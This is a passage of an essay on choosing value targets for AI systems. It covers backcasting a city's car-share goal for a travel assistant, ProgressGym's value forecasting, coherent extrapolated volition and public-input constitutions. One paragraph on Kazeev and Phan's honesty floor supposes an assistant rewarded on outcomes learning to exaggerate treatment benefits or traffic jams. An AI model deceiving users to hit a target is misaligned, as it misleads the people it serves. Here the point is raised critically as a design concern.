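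*Sustainability as a Problem of Design*, by Robinson, Carmichael and colleagues, reports on a five-year project in the Georgia Basin, a region of western Canada, that ended in 2004. According to Quist, residents used a computer model to choose features of the region's future, looked at the consequences, judged whether they liked them and tried again. A later version, MetroQuest, presents the results without numbers and hides the calculations. People who dislike charts can therefore take part in a session, but it is harder for them to notice and dispute an assumption in the model.

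### A Hungarian panel's future for AI

Backcasters have rarely studied AI. Köves, Feher and colleagues (*Entangled AI*, 2024) searched leading journals and found no earlier backcast of a desirable future for AI in general. They ran one in Hungary in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release.

Their panel had 16 members, most of whom worked on AI or other technology. They included developers from industry, university researchers, a lawyer, a journalist and two people who ran nonprofit technology projects. All were white and all but one were men. Köves and colleagues had tried to recruit a more varied group and say that the panel's makeup reflected the field in Hungary.

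The panel met for two one-day workshops. On the first day, the members wrote short headlines from an ideal future and discussed them in small groups that kept changing. The researchers combined the results into one text, which the members reviewed and revised before the second workshop. The groups then set goals for 2060 in four areas and worked out supporting steps for 2050, 2040 and 2025. The panel spent about five hours on the vision and four on working backward from it. Afterward, the researchers mapped how the panel thought the elements of its future affected one another.

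Individual well-being is at the center of the map, and ten other factors feed directly into it. Many factors also influence ecological sustainability, social justice, social well-being and social resilience. The panel thought the preconditions for this future included human oversight of how AI develops, open-source knowledge, and recognition for useful work that is now unpaid. Its members wanted people to be able to opt out of using AI and wanted control of it to be decentralized, because one system running through every part of life would make society dependent and fragile. Köves and colleagues call the result "entangled AI", a term the panel did not use.

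The panel expected AI to reflect the values of the people who use it. It would help them seek profit if they used it for that, and it would treat the world as unequal if they regarded the world as inherently unequal. Kenward and Sinclair similarly worry about machines that copy prevailing norms. The panel answered that people's values would have to change, and that AI would then reflect the new values.

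The resulting specification combines a story with a set of principles. The map shows that social justice should increase but sets no target level, so two governments could adopt this vision and pursue opposite policies. The dated steps are more useful for checking progress, and since 2025 has passed, someone could now compare the first set with what happened. Köves and colleagues intended the exercise to inform policy, not to train a model.

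They consider it an advantage that the method kept the panel away from pessimistic outcomes. But people who describe only an ideal may never mention what they most want to prevent, and for AI that could be easier to agree on. A third workshop could have used Robinson's idea of working back from an unwanted future. Choosing who sits on such a panel is also a question of legitimacy, and even with a perfect method, sixteen specialists could not settle the future of AI for Hungary.

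### Living part of the future early

All of these methods require people to judge a life they have not tried. In prefiguration, people live part of a desired future now, for example by living in eco-villages or by giving up flying and working out how to have a good life without it. *Walking together by asking questions* (Saglietti, Holmén and Holmberg, 2026) reviews 118 publications on backcasting and prefiguration to see what each could contribute to the other.

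Backcasters usually keep means and ends separate. Saglietti and colleagues give the example of an energy project whose goal is zero fossil carbon emissions. Switching from oil to biofuels is one means to that goal, and a group that mistakes it for the goal may stop looking for other means. People who practice prefiguration instead want their means to resemble their ends, so a movement for a more democratic society makes its own decisions democratically. In some versions of prefiguration, people discover the end only by trying things out.

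Saglietti and colleagues think backcasters could learn from prefiguration to act sooner and pay more attention to how a change feels. They think people who practice prefiguration could borrow backcasting's more structured ways of understanding the system they want to change. In the combination they propose, "prefigurative backcasting", people share a common direction, look for places in present life with potential for change, and experiment there. The proposal comes from a literature review, so it still needs a trial comparing it with ordinary backcasting.

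In the city, a few hundred households could live for three months as if it were 2040, using a temporary night bus and borrowed cargo bikes, with their cars parked in a distant garage. They might find that the bus matters less than a dry place to keep a bike, which nobody had mentioned in the workshops. The trial would also produce a record of people living roughly as the city has chosen, which the city's trip logs lack. Developers could use such records as worked examples for the travel assistant, although nobody has tested this. The households would be volunteers, so their experience would probably make the change look easier than it would be for everyone else.

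### What happened after earlier exercises

Backcasters have published far more plans than evaluations. Kishita and colleagues found 753 papers on backcasting from 1973 to 2022. When Quist reviewed the evidence in 2007, most evaluations had looked at what participants learned or at results shortly after a project ended. One had revisited projects of the Dutch technology programme after three years, and none had tried to measure the impact after five years or more. Quist already knew that the amount of follow-up after five to ten years varied considerably between projects.

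Later reports are not encouraging. Kishita and colleagues summarize five projects, including two Dutch ones in which Quist took part. The first, a plan for sustainable food consumption by 2040, led to proposals but limited implementation, and its clearest effect was that other researchers repeated the method. The second, a plan for sustainable lifestyles, had no clear impact in the Netherlands. These verdicts are more credible because researchers have little reason to understate the impact of their own work. Of the other three projects, one led to reports for policymakers, another produced feedback from households, and the Swedish transport study was too recent to judge.

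*Integrating Backcasting & Decision Analytic Approaches to Policy Formulation* describes backcasting as often only weakly linked to present policymaking, and proposes ending each exercise with a formal analysis of the decisions people face now. Quist reports that the SusHouse researchers found it very difficult to get anyone to act on their results. Vergragt, who worked on that project, concluded that a shared vision is not enough, and that organizers also need to understand why participants came and what their organizations stand to gain. For example, a bus company may send someone to a workshop on the city in 2040 mainly to learn what its competitors are planning.

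Lovins's paper has been tested over the longest period. RMI (2012), the institute Lovins co-founded, compared it with what the United States had done by then. The country's energy use closely matched Lovins's graph, at half of what it would have needed at 1975 levels of efficiency, but its energy sources did not, since it still depended on fossil fuels. The match in energy use does not show that the plan worked, because higher prices and new technology also reduced energy use, and no one can observe what the country would have done without the paper.

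This record is little help in judging whether people can describe a good target, since most projects stalled for other reasons. It does suggest that describing a target is not enough to reach it. Training a model on the target might help, because thousands of residents would then encounter the plan while making daily decisions instead of in a report. But a model cannot build the bus lanes, and the city would still need someone with a budget to act on the agenda.

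### Working back from 2040

To backcast from its own target, the city first has to separate what it wants from how it might get there. A simple test is whether residents would miss something if the city reached the target without it. If express buses carried people just as well, few would miss a tram, so the tram is a measure for reaching the target. If poorer residents stopped going out, they would miss their trips, so the number of trips they make belongs in the end state.

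In principle, planners can make this backward reasoning precise. Let G(2040) be the set of all conditions of the city that satisfy the end state. For each earlier year t, let G(t) contain every condition from which some affordable set of measures leads into G(t + 1). Planners can work backward to G(2026). If the city's present condition is in that set, at least one route to the target exists. If it is not, the city has to find new measures, spend more, or change the target or its date. In practice, participants approximate these sets through discussion and rough figures.

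Suppose the car share can fall by at most 1 percentage point a year while good alternatives are missing, and by at most 3 points a year once they are running. (These rates are invented.) If the alternatives start in year T, the largest possible fall between 2026 and 2040 is

(T − 2026) + 3 × (2040 − T) = 4094 − 2T.

The city needs a fall of 30 points, so T can be no later than 2032. If the services take four years to build, the city has to commit money and street space by 2028. The full backcast might look like this:

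| Year | Condition that has to hold | Measures that could bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| 2040 | Cars make up at most 30% of trips, and no income group makes fewer trips than in 2026 | Whatever has worked by then |
| 2036 | Cars make up at most 42% of trips | Parking charges, lower fares, car-free streets |
| 2032 | Cars make up at most 54% of trips, and nearly all residents can reach work, school and a hospital without one, day and night | Trams, express buses, night buses, clinics closer to homes |
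| 2028 | The city has committed the money and street space for these services | A budget vote, bus lanes on existing roads, a charge on driving |

A straight line from 60% to 30% would put the car share at about 47% in 2032. A city at 54% that year would be exactly on schedule, but it would seem to be failing if judged by that line. The line would also hide the most urgent date, 2028, because the decision due that year hardly affects the car share at first.

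The dated conditions also help determine what the assistant should suggest before the new services exist, which the target alone left open. In 2029 it should not send a nurse to a night bus that starts in 2032. It could suggest a shared taxi and tell the city that another resident needed a bus at that hour. Nobody has yet trained a model on dated conditions of this kind.

The right-hand column must stay open to change. If the tram loses its funding in 2029, express buses could still meet the condition for 2032, and the city would not need to vote again on its goal. Developers should keep the two columns separate for the same reason. An assistant rewarded for tram rides would keep recommending the tram even where a bus got people to the hospital faster.

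## Could the target be forecast instead of chosen?

A city that backcasts has to agree on a target first, which may take years. Some researchers would instead forecast how people's values will change and train a model toward that forecast. Slavery seemed normal to many people who lived with it, and a model aligned to majority opinion in 1700 might have defended it. A model that could anticipate the later change in opinion could reflect it before it happened. Researchers can also check a forecast against what people later believe, which they cannot do with a moral theory.

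### Nine centuries of stand-ins

*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls this idea progress alignment and introduces a set of tests for it. The tests use language models as stand-ins for people from different periods, whose values another model could learn.

ProgressGym uses 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, nearly all of it English, including books, laws and letters. A separate language model corrected scanning errors and modernized the language. For each century from the 13th to the 21st, ProgressGym has two versions of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on that century's text. All 18 models were then taught to answer questions, using about 3,000 exchanges that contained no moral opinions or references to a particular period.

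A 5,104-item questionnaire scores each model's values on 19 traits, such as reluctance to deceive and loyalty to one's group. The similarity of two models is the cosine of the angle between their score vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction.

Qiu and colleagues set three challenges, each of which takes an AI system through the centuries in order:

- In PG-Follow, the system sees the answers of each century's stand-in and has to match that century's values. A perfect score is 8.
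- In PG-Predict, it gets the same information but earns more for resembling later centuries. For each century, the score counts the system's highest similarity to that century or any later one. A perfect score is 45.
- In PG-Coevolve, the system also influences a simulated person. At each step, the researchers fine-tune this person on the next century's answers and then on the system's answers. They score the person's values as in PG-Predict, again out of 45.

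PG-Coevolve should reproduce the feedback loop that can lead to lock-in. But in the published pseudocode, the system keeps learning from the original historical stand-ins rather than from the person it has influenced, so half of the loop is missing.

The stand-ins also may not represent their centuries well, because Llama 3 had already learned from modern text. A published sample from the larger 13th-century model includes the claim that in many monarchies "the King is often considered to be appointed by God", which sounds more like a modern encyclopedia than medieval writing. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models have limited ability to reflect historical trends. Models of different centuries gave very similar results on basic moral questions. Qiu and colleagues suggest that basic morality has been fairly stable, but the models may also have learned little history. Either way, a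 system that never changed its values could score well on those questions.

### Extending the line

They compared two kinds of method. Lifelong methods follow people's values by realigning the system each century to their latest answers. Extrapolative methods estimate a future century's answers and align the system to those. Each kind has an iterative version, which continues from the previous century's system, and an independent version, which starts again from the original system.

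The extrapolation is simple. For a question with two possible answers, let w be +1 if a century's stand-in prefers the first answer and −1 if it prefers the second. The backward difference is the change since the previous century,

∇w_n = w_n − w_(n−1),

and taking the difference of the differences gives ∇²w, and so on. An extrapolation of order M assumes that

∇^(M+1) w = 0

from now on. Order zero repeats the latest answer, which amounts to following. Order one extends a straight line through the last two answers, and order two extends a parabola through the last three. (The main text of *ProgressGym* sets the M-th difference to zero, but that would make order one the same as following. A theorem in the appendix fits a polynomial of degree M to the last M + 1 centuries, which gives the rule above.)

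Qiu and colleagues tested order one looking one century ahead and order two looking two centuries ahead. The forecasts are

order one: w_(n+1) = 2w_n − w_(n−1)

order two: w_(n+2) = 6w_n − 8w_(n−1) + 3w_(n−2).

| Answers in the last three centuries | Following | Order one | Order two |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, +1 | +1 | +3 | +11 |
| −1, +1, +1 | +1 | +1 | −5 |
| +1, +1, +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

A forecast of +3 means a strong preference, so the training data include that example three times, up to a limit of five. In the second row, people changed their minds once and kept the new view. If the first answer condemns slavery, order two predicts that people will soon strongly favor slavery again.

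### Did forecasting beat following?

The experiments used the 8-billion-parameter models and two ways of training on preferences. One was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward-model method described earlier. The other was direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. These are the scores of the better version, iterative or independent, in each case:

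| Method | Follow, RLHF (of 8) | Follow, DPO (of 8) | Predict, RLHF (of 45) | Predict, DPO (of 45) | Coevolve, DPO (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following | 4.3 | 7.0 | 23.3 | 31.7 | 36.7 |
| Order one | 6.2 | 6.9 | 27.2 | 31.3 | 36.5 |
| Order two | 6.8 | 6.7 | 29.5 | 30.1 | 39.0 |

All three methods finished under the same conditions in nine comparisons, counting the iterative and independent versions separately. Following did best in six, order two in three, and order one in none, although order one did worst in only three. Following, which makes no predictions, had the highest score for prediction, 31.7.

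The RLHF scores are hard to interpret because training sometimes destroyed a model's ability to follow instructions, and the model then scored zero for that round. Neither extrapolative method completed PG-Coevolve with RLHF, while following scored 38.6. Most of the DPO differences are small and have no reported margins of error. Qiu and colleagues describe the results as "merely exploratory and far from conclusive".

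No published work seems to have repeated the comparison with better stand-ins. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) groups ProgressGym with other research on alignment that responds to gradual changes in norms, but none of the other projects it describes in that group forecast values. One evaluates a system by how satisfied different parties are over a whole course of events instead of after each output.

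A mathematical model from Google DeepMind helps show what forecasting could add. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, give every simulated person an AI assistant that keeps an estimate of that person's values. At each step, the person's values move toward those that suit present conditions, at a rate w, and toward the assistant's estimate, at a rate α. The estimate moves toward the person's values at a rate λ. If conditions change steadily, people end up behind them by

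(1/w) × (1 + α/λ) steps.

With the default settings (w = 0.05, α = λ = 0.1), people lag by 40 steps, compared with 20 if the assistant had no influence. An assistant that learned five times as fast would cut the lag to 24, but even faster learning could not bring it below 20, because the assistant would still be following people who are behind.

An assistant that forecast correctly could do better. If its estimate stayed five steps ahead of the person's values in the right direction, the same equations would give a lag of 10, but five steps in the wrong direction would give a lag of 30. Tomašev and colleagues do not consider such an assistant. They recommend assistants that adapt, and in their simulations conditions drift at random, so there would be no trend to forecast. Their model also assumes that conditions determine which values are best, whereas a city that votes for fewer cars wants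 to change its conditions.

### Forecasting a survey

Real opinion data give a more direct test than simulated centuries. *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (Ghenis, 2026) used the General Social Survey, which has asked over 75,000 Americans about their attitudes since 1972. Ghenis gave language models the past percentages for a question and asked for a single estimate of the percentage in a later year.

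In one test, an older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, received data up to 2010 and predicted the 2024 results for 16 questions. Its average error was 6.4 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for assuming no change since 2010. It got the direction of change right on 14 questions according to the results table, or 15 according to the text. It mostly predicted too little change. For example, it predicted that support for legal abortion for any reason would rise from 44% to 46%, but support rose to 60%.

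The model's training data ran to September 2021 and may have covered most of the change, so this was not really a 14-year forecast. Such overlap can make a model look better in retrospective tests than it is at forecasting. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT's inflation forecasts matched standard benchmarks when it was asked to pretend that the date was earlier, but its forecasts of future inflation were largely inaccurate and out of date.

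Ghenis also ran a cleaner test with GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, before the 2024 survey began. The share of Americans who said same-sex relations were not wrong at all had risen from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021. GPT-4o predicted 69% for 2024, with a 90% confidence interval of 66% to 72%. The result was 55%. A straight line through the 2018 and 2021 figures would have given 67%, and assuming no change would have given 62%, both closer than GPT-4o's prediction. For marijuana legalization, GPT-4o predicted 73% and the result was 68%, a smaller error but still outside its interval. Newer models may forecast better, and two questions are too few to show how often any model would miss a reversal.

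Part of the drop in acceptance may be an artifact of the survey's move from in-person interviews to mostly online answers, which can make people more candid. But acceptance fell among Democrats, independents and Republicans, and it fell from 79% to 69% among people under 30. This does not fit the common idea that opinion becomes more liberal as younger generations replace older ones. Political scientists have found that a movement's success often provokes organized opposition. If so, a trend can cause its own reversal, which is hard to predict from the trend's past speed.

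Ghenis presents the drop as evidence that forecasts miss reversals, but also argues that the drop may be short-term noise and that alignment should aim at the 48-year trend. Both readings are possible, but the second makes the forecast very hard to refute, because a forecaster can dismiss almost any survey that contradicts it as short-term noise.

### Was it a change of mind or a bad day?

The same problem arises even over two weeks. In the kidney study described earlier, people changed 6–20% of their answers to identical cases. To find out why, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session. The model estimated how much weight the person gave to eight facts about the patients, such as years on the waiting list and number of children.

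The 147 participants with the steadiest answers and weights relied more and more on whichever fact mattered most to them. The 153 with the least steady answers and weights kept using many facts, but the weight they gave each fact changed considerably from session to session. The other 104 had either relatively stable answers or relatively stable weights, but not both.

Someone who relies more and more on one fact, such as waiting time, could be tired or could have worked out what matters, and we can't tell which from their choices alone. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to ask people for their reasons. Extrapolating the change might lead to the prediction that the person will eventually decide by waiting time alone.

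Extrapolation also magnifies random error. Suppose every measurement of people's values contains an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. Following has an error of the same size. Order-one extrapolation has an error of √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2, and order-two extrapolation, looking two steps ahead, has an error of √(6² + 8² + 3²), or about 10.4. ProgressGym's limit of five copies per example restrains this, but it applies equally to real and false trends. A forecaster therefore needs either very clean data or some knowledge of why people are changing their minds.

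### What people would want if they knew more

Ghenis also suggests predicting what people would value under better conditions, with more wealth, better information and time to deliberate. In the 2024 survey, 67% of people in the richest quarter accepted same-sex relations, compared with 43% in the poorest. But education or where people live could explain much of this difference, so it does not show that making everyone richer would change their values.

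This version of the proposal resembles coherent extrapolated volition, a forecast of what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man named Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision but not help him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would ask for if he knew the facts.

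The full proposal applies this to humanity. The imagined people would also be more like the people they wish to be, and would have developed further together. A superintelligent system would act where their wishes agree. A city resident who drives because she wrongly thinks the bus takes an hour is like Fred, and correcting that one belief would settle her case. Someone who would come to prefer a quiet street only after living on one for ten years requires a much longer extrapolation.

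Yudkowsky describes three things that can go wrong with such an extrapolation:

- Spread means that a person's wishes could develop in several directions, so the result is unpredictable.
- Muddle means that the wishes contradict each other, as when someone would complain about having a banana and also about not having one.
- Distance means that the person would find the result hard to understand or accept, even with an explanation.

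All three should make the system more cautious, especially when it acts to bring something about. Yudkowsky wants it to need much less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity toward one particular future. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused wish held by 60%. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

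According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* page, the main objections are that the procedure would be extremely hard to carry out and that human values might not converge. The procedure could be designed to fail safely if values did not converge, which partly answers the second objection but would leave the system without a target. The page also reports that Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost immediately, partly because it confused a method for setting an AI's goals with a description of a nice place to live.

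Another difficulty is that nobody can check a prediction of what residents would want if they knew more and thought faster. A survey in 2040 could test a forecast of residents' actual opinions that year, but it couldn't reach these hypothetical residents. The prediction also depends on how designers define the improvement. One designer might imagine residents with more facts about air pollution and another might imagine them with more experience of life without a car, and the two could get different answers.

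Yudkowsky warns people against using the idea of extrapolated volition on each other. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a politician should not claim to be carrying out Fred's volition. The same applies to a developer who asks a language model what better-informed residents would want and then trains an assistant on the reply. That reply would be a guess based on existing text, and residents could reasonably reject it.

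Even so, extrapolated volition addresses a weakness Qiu and colleagues recognize in their own method. Every item in their questionnaire had to make sense in any of the nine centuries, so extrapolation could strengthen or reverse an existing view but never introduce a new moral idea. They think new ideas have been a main force in moral progress, and suggest using AI for moral philosophy as well as for analyzing data. The *ProgressGym* slides from the same group, PKU-Alignment at Peking University, name coherent extrapolated volition as the philosophical model for using AI in moral philosophy. The slides describe historical data as more objective and reflection as more powerful.

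### Why a forecast cannot replace the choice

Extrapolation formulas contain only past answers multiplied by fixed numbers. A language model uses the past in a more complicated way, but it also learns only from the past. If the hypothetical city's car share was 50% in 2006, 55% in 2016 and 60% in 2026, a straight line gives 65% in 2036. Forecasting values instead of behavior might help, since support for fewer cars could be rising while traffic grows. Such a forecast could estimate how many residents will want fewer cars, but it would not supply the 30% target.

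A correct forecast can also be a worse target than present values. A perfect forecaster in 15th-century Europe would have foreseen the Atlantic slave trade and the arguments people would make for it. PG-Predict would reward a system for adopting those arguments early, because it scores resemblance to later centuries. Qiu and colleagues say they make no prior assumption about the direction of progress, but in practice this means counting whatever happened next as progress.

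Even if the very long trend has been good, a system would need a standard other than the trend to recognize detours like the slave trade and ignore them. If a forecast showed that people in 2060 will be crueler to foreigners, few developers would train a model to be crueler now. They would reject the forecast for a moral reason, and the same reason would justify accepting a more welcome forecast.

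A better argument for giving forecasts some authority is that people often change their minds because they have learned something, and a prediction of such a change is evidence about what is true or good. If residents of similar cities opposed a charge on driving, lived with it and came to support it, their experience should count for something in a city that is still debating one. But this argument holds only if experience caused the change. People may also have stopped objecting because they had given up, or because an assistant kept telling them the charge was popular. A model trained toward a forecast can help make it come true, which makes it harder to find out what people would have thought without the model.

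According to Tomašev and colleagues, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person whose values change over time should choose by a weighted combination of past, present and expected future values. A city could do something similar by giving some weight to what residents will probably want in 2040. Someone would still have to choose that weight, because the forecast does not determine it.

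Ghenis accepts much of this, treating forecasts as information for democratic deliberation and opposing their use to override people's stated preferences without a democratic mandate. The paper also recommends publishing a forecast's assumptions, reporting a range of values instead of a single number, and checking the forecast against each new survey.

Used like this, forecasts could help the city. Planners already need them to tell whether present trends will miss the target. A forecast of opinion could show that support for a driving charge is likely to collapse if the charge starts before the night buses do, which would be a reason to start the buses first. It could also show that residents may come to regret an irreversible decision, such as building over the last rail corridor. Yudkowsky's rule that stopping something should take less agreement than starting it suits this last use, because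 keeping the corridor leaves the decision to the people who will live there in 2040.

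## Who may choose the future, and what makes the choice legitimate?

When an assistant suggests cars because residents drive, its suggestions can be justified by the residents' own choices. This justification doesn't work for an assistant that aims for a car share of 30%, because most of those choices were to drive. Its authority has to come from the decision to adopt the target, so it matters who made that decision and how. Kenward and Sinclair's complaint about engineers who impose their own idea of progress applies equally to a planning office or a mayor.

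Many of the people who will live with the result cannot take part in the choice. Suppose one in twenty of a city's residents dies or leaves each year and a newborn or newcomer replaces them. In 2040, only about 49% of residents (0.95¹⁴) will have lived there in 2026, some of them as children. Doing nothing raises the same problem, because if the city keeps building for cars, people who had no say will inherit the roads and parking garages.

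### Fair agreement among those affected

One answer is that legitimacy depends on the procedure. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) cites the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument that developers should use a process that gives nobody an arbitrary advantage to look for principles that people widely regard as fair, rather than try to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. People who dislike the principles may still accept them if the process was fair. In the city, a fair process might mean inviting drivers from the outer districts in proportion to their numbers, and not letting the tram company pay for the meetings.

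Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reach a similar position by criticizing how developers use preferences. According to *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026), they argue that developers treat preferences as values, although preferences can be fleeting and belong to individuals, while many AI systems serve groups. They propose that everyone with a stake in a system negotiate the norms for its particular role. Li gives the example of a hospital, where nurses may focus on holistic care and physicians on diagnosis. Averaging their preferences would hide this difference, but both professions accept principles such as patient autonomy and could negotiate from those principles.

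Negotiating a change favors those who like the present arrangement, because they can keep it by refusing to agree. In the city, the 60% car share stays if the talks collapse, so drivers start with the kind of arbitrary advantage that the process should remove. Somebody also has to decide who counts as affected before the talks begin. Commuters from nearby villages have a good claim, and so do the residents of 2040, who cannot attend.

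Li adds that participation puts the work on communities, and that the quality of participation depends on their existing social infrastructure. A neighborhood with an active residents' association will probably get the night bus it wants, while one without may not hear about the meeting. Leaving such groups out changes the result. Li cites research with historically disadvantaged groups in the United States, whose proposed rules for AI differed from those of developers.

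### A floor that no vote may lower

Kazeev and Phan's deeper objection to relying on procedure is that a fair negotiation among parties with bad values may just approve those values. They cite surveys in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe is never justifiable, and about 30% of adults worldwide thought that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. An assistant that faithfully represented such views would help sustain them. Kazeev and Phan therefore propose the four minimum standards mentioned earlier, which they call a floor.

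The four standards have different jobs. Competence, meaning that the system actually solves the user's problem, is the objective. Accuracy, honesty and lawfulness are constraints, so the system should pick

the answer with the highest competence among those that are accurate, honest and lawful.

If no answer qualifies, the system declines. Kazeev and Phan explain why honesty should not be just another term in the score. Exaggerating how well a treatment works can make patients stick to it, so a system graded on outcomes would learn to exaggerate. If honesty only carried some weight in the score, the system would still lie whenever the gain in outcomes outweighed the penalty. Similarly, a city assistant rewarded for reducing the share of trips made by car might learn to exaggerate traffic jams. The floor forbids this, however many residents voted for the target.

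Above the floor, Kazeev and Phan allow systems to adapt their language and manners to the user. Systems can also take different sides in what Kazeev and Phan call legitimate value tradeoffs, where no outside benchmark settles the disagreement and either side is compatible with the floor. One example is growth versus conservation. A choice between a 30% and a 60% car share seems to be the same kind of disagreement, so the floor restricts how the assistant may pursue the target but leaves open who should choose it.

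Critics might say that the floor of accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness is a product of Western culture. Kazeev and Phan grant that any defense of it comes from some tradition, but they reply that each standard can be checked against something other than public opinion: accuracy against facts, competence against results, honesty against the model's own estimates of what is true, and lawfulness against whether rules apply predictably to everyone. Another objection is that democratically negotiated norms have a legitimacy that principles written by experts lack. Kazeev and Phan answer that a legitimate process can still produce bad norms, as when majorities have excluded minorities. They add that aligning a model to "aggregate preferences" in practice means aligning it to whichever annotators the budget covered.

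Kazeev and Phan grant that users may leave an honest assistant for a flattering one, but reply that AI companies already treat flattery as a defect, and they expect its harms to change the market eventually. They also argue that regulations calling for "human-centered values" cover things like safety, rights and transparency, and do not oblige anyone to copy what people currently prefer. Economists dispute the theory of failing institutions that Kazeev and Phan rely on, as the two acknowledge, and they describe institutions and values as reinforcing each other. They think coherent extrapolated volition would permit too much, because an idealized humanity might approve of a lie told out of kindness.

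The replies about culture and democracy are convincing within their scope, but the floor rules out less than Kazeev and Phan suggest. Physical punishment at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions, so the lawfulness standard does not rule it out there. The competence standard might, since the practice harms children, but only if somebody has decided that a child's health matters more than obedience. Likewise, a city could lawfully and openly reach 30% by making driving too expensive for poor residents, and an assistant could help with this while being accurate and honest. To prevent this, the city needs both standards for the assistant and a protection for people, such as the earlier condition that no income group makes fewer trips than in 2026.

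Somebody also has to maintain the floor. Kazeev and Phan propose publishing each version with its reasons and letting affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. They see no need for a new institution, because benchmarks, audits and safety institutes already do much of this work. Few of these are directly accountable to voters, so the floor has a legitimacy problem too. It is a smaller problem than the target's, since most people say they want an assistant that tells them the truth.

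### Leaving the choice to elected bodies

The city council already decides on roads, fares and parking. The simplest answer is to let it choose the target and require developers to accept it, as a bus company accepts the routes in its contract. Residents who lose the vote then know who decided and can go to court, campaign against the plan or elect someone else. Unlike any workshop or AI company, the council also controls the money for the night bus. Invited groups can advise the council but are not accountable to residents in this way, an objection that critics also raise against transition management.

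Kazeev and Phan are cautious about official endorsement. They describe regulations as compromises negotiated under existing power structures, which do not show that the values in them are correct. A council vote does not show this either, but a council can have the legitimate authority to decide about cars even if it makes the wrong decision.

Their treatment of unjust laws is useful here, because a council might give the assistant improper orders. They distinguish laws that require a system to omit something from laws that require it to state a falsehood. The European right to be forgotten, which makes search engines remove certain results, is an example of the first kind. A developer can comply with such a law, read it as narrowly as possible and tell users about the omission. If a law compels false statements, no answer meets the floor, and the developer must either violate it or leave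 the market. By this standard, the council could have the assistant list bus routes first and tell users so, but could not have it add ten minutes to every driving estimate.

Elected bodies have two weaknesses when choosing a distant target. Their members answer to voters over the next few years, while a bad decision may harm people in 2040. And a council that adopts a target has not necessarily authorized anyone to pursue it through an AI system. Residents can see a parking charge and complain about it, but a changed default in an AI assistant reaches each of them privately, and many may never notice. The council should therefore vote separately on what the assistant may do, tell residents about it and let them turn it off.

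The three answers are more compatible than their supporters' disagreements suggest. The council is best placed to choose, but the floor limits what it can ask of the assistant. Before voting, the council can use a fair public process to learn what residents want. AI companies have already tried parts of such a process.

### What the public has told AI companies

Huang and colleagues, from Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, trained what they believe was the first language model to use principles from a public process. They recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but left out people who had never read or talked about generative AI. Participants submitted 1,127 proposed rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals through Polis, an online platform for finding agreement. The researchers kept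 275 of the proposals after removing duplicates, nonsense and other unsuitable ones.

The researchers did not select statements by simple majority. Polis divided participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns, and each statement s then received the score

GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s),

where GAC stands for group-aware consensus. Suppose 95% of a group of 700 people support a statement, and 40% of a group of 300. Overall support is 78.5%, but the score is only 0.38. The cutoff was about 0.72, so this statement would fail.

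*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That is only partly right, because the score lets a large enough minority block a statement. But this protects a minority only if its members vote differently from everyone else on many questions. Wheelchair users, for example, might disagree with everyone else about one rule but agree about the rest, in which case they would not form a group of their own.

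Huang and colleagues turned the selected statements into a constitution and trained one model on it and another on Anthropic's own constitution, keeping everything else the same. The two documents shared about half of their concepts. The public version emphasized objectivity and accessibility more, and it more often described good behavior than prohibited bad behavior. Both models answered about 72% of general knowledge questions and 85% of school mathematics problems correctly. The public model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a bias test, including disability.

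A public's choice of rules for a model can differ from its opinions. The public model's rules came from a representative sample of Americans, but its answers to opinion survey questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans than the other model's, and this was true for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion, as a model trained to be impartial might.

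They had no direct measure of whether the model obeyed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) likewise noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows each principle. The comparison therefore shows that public rules changed the model without making it less capable, but it does not show that participants got the behavior they voted for.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a different method. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranking four possible answers to each prompt and explaining their choices. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. The two rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Most disagreements involved political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism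 of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. The 80% figure may be somewhat too high, because the reasoning model had been trained on human preferences and could have relied on those instead of the document.

OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes, some written by a researcher and some by a model. After an internal review, it adopted some of them, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant, and it acknowledges that a process with so many automated parts may not be legitimate enough. The process produced a revised document but no test of how a model trained on it behaved. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in more public feedback of this kind. Participants in such a process advise a company, which makes the final decision.

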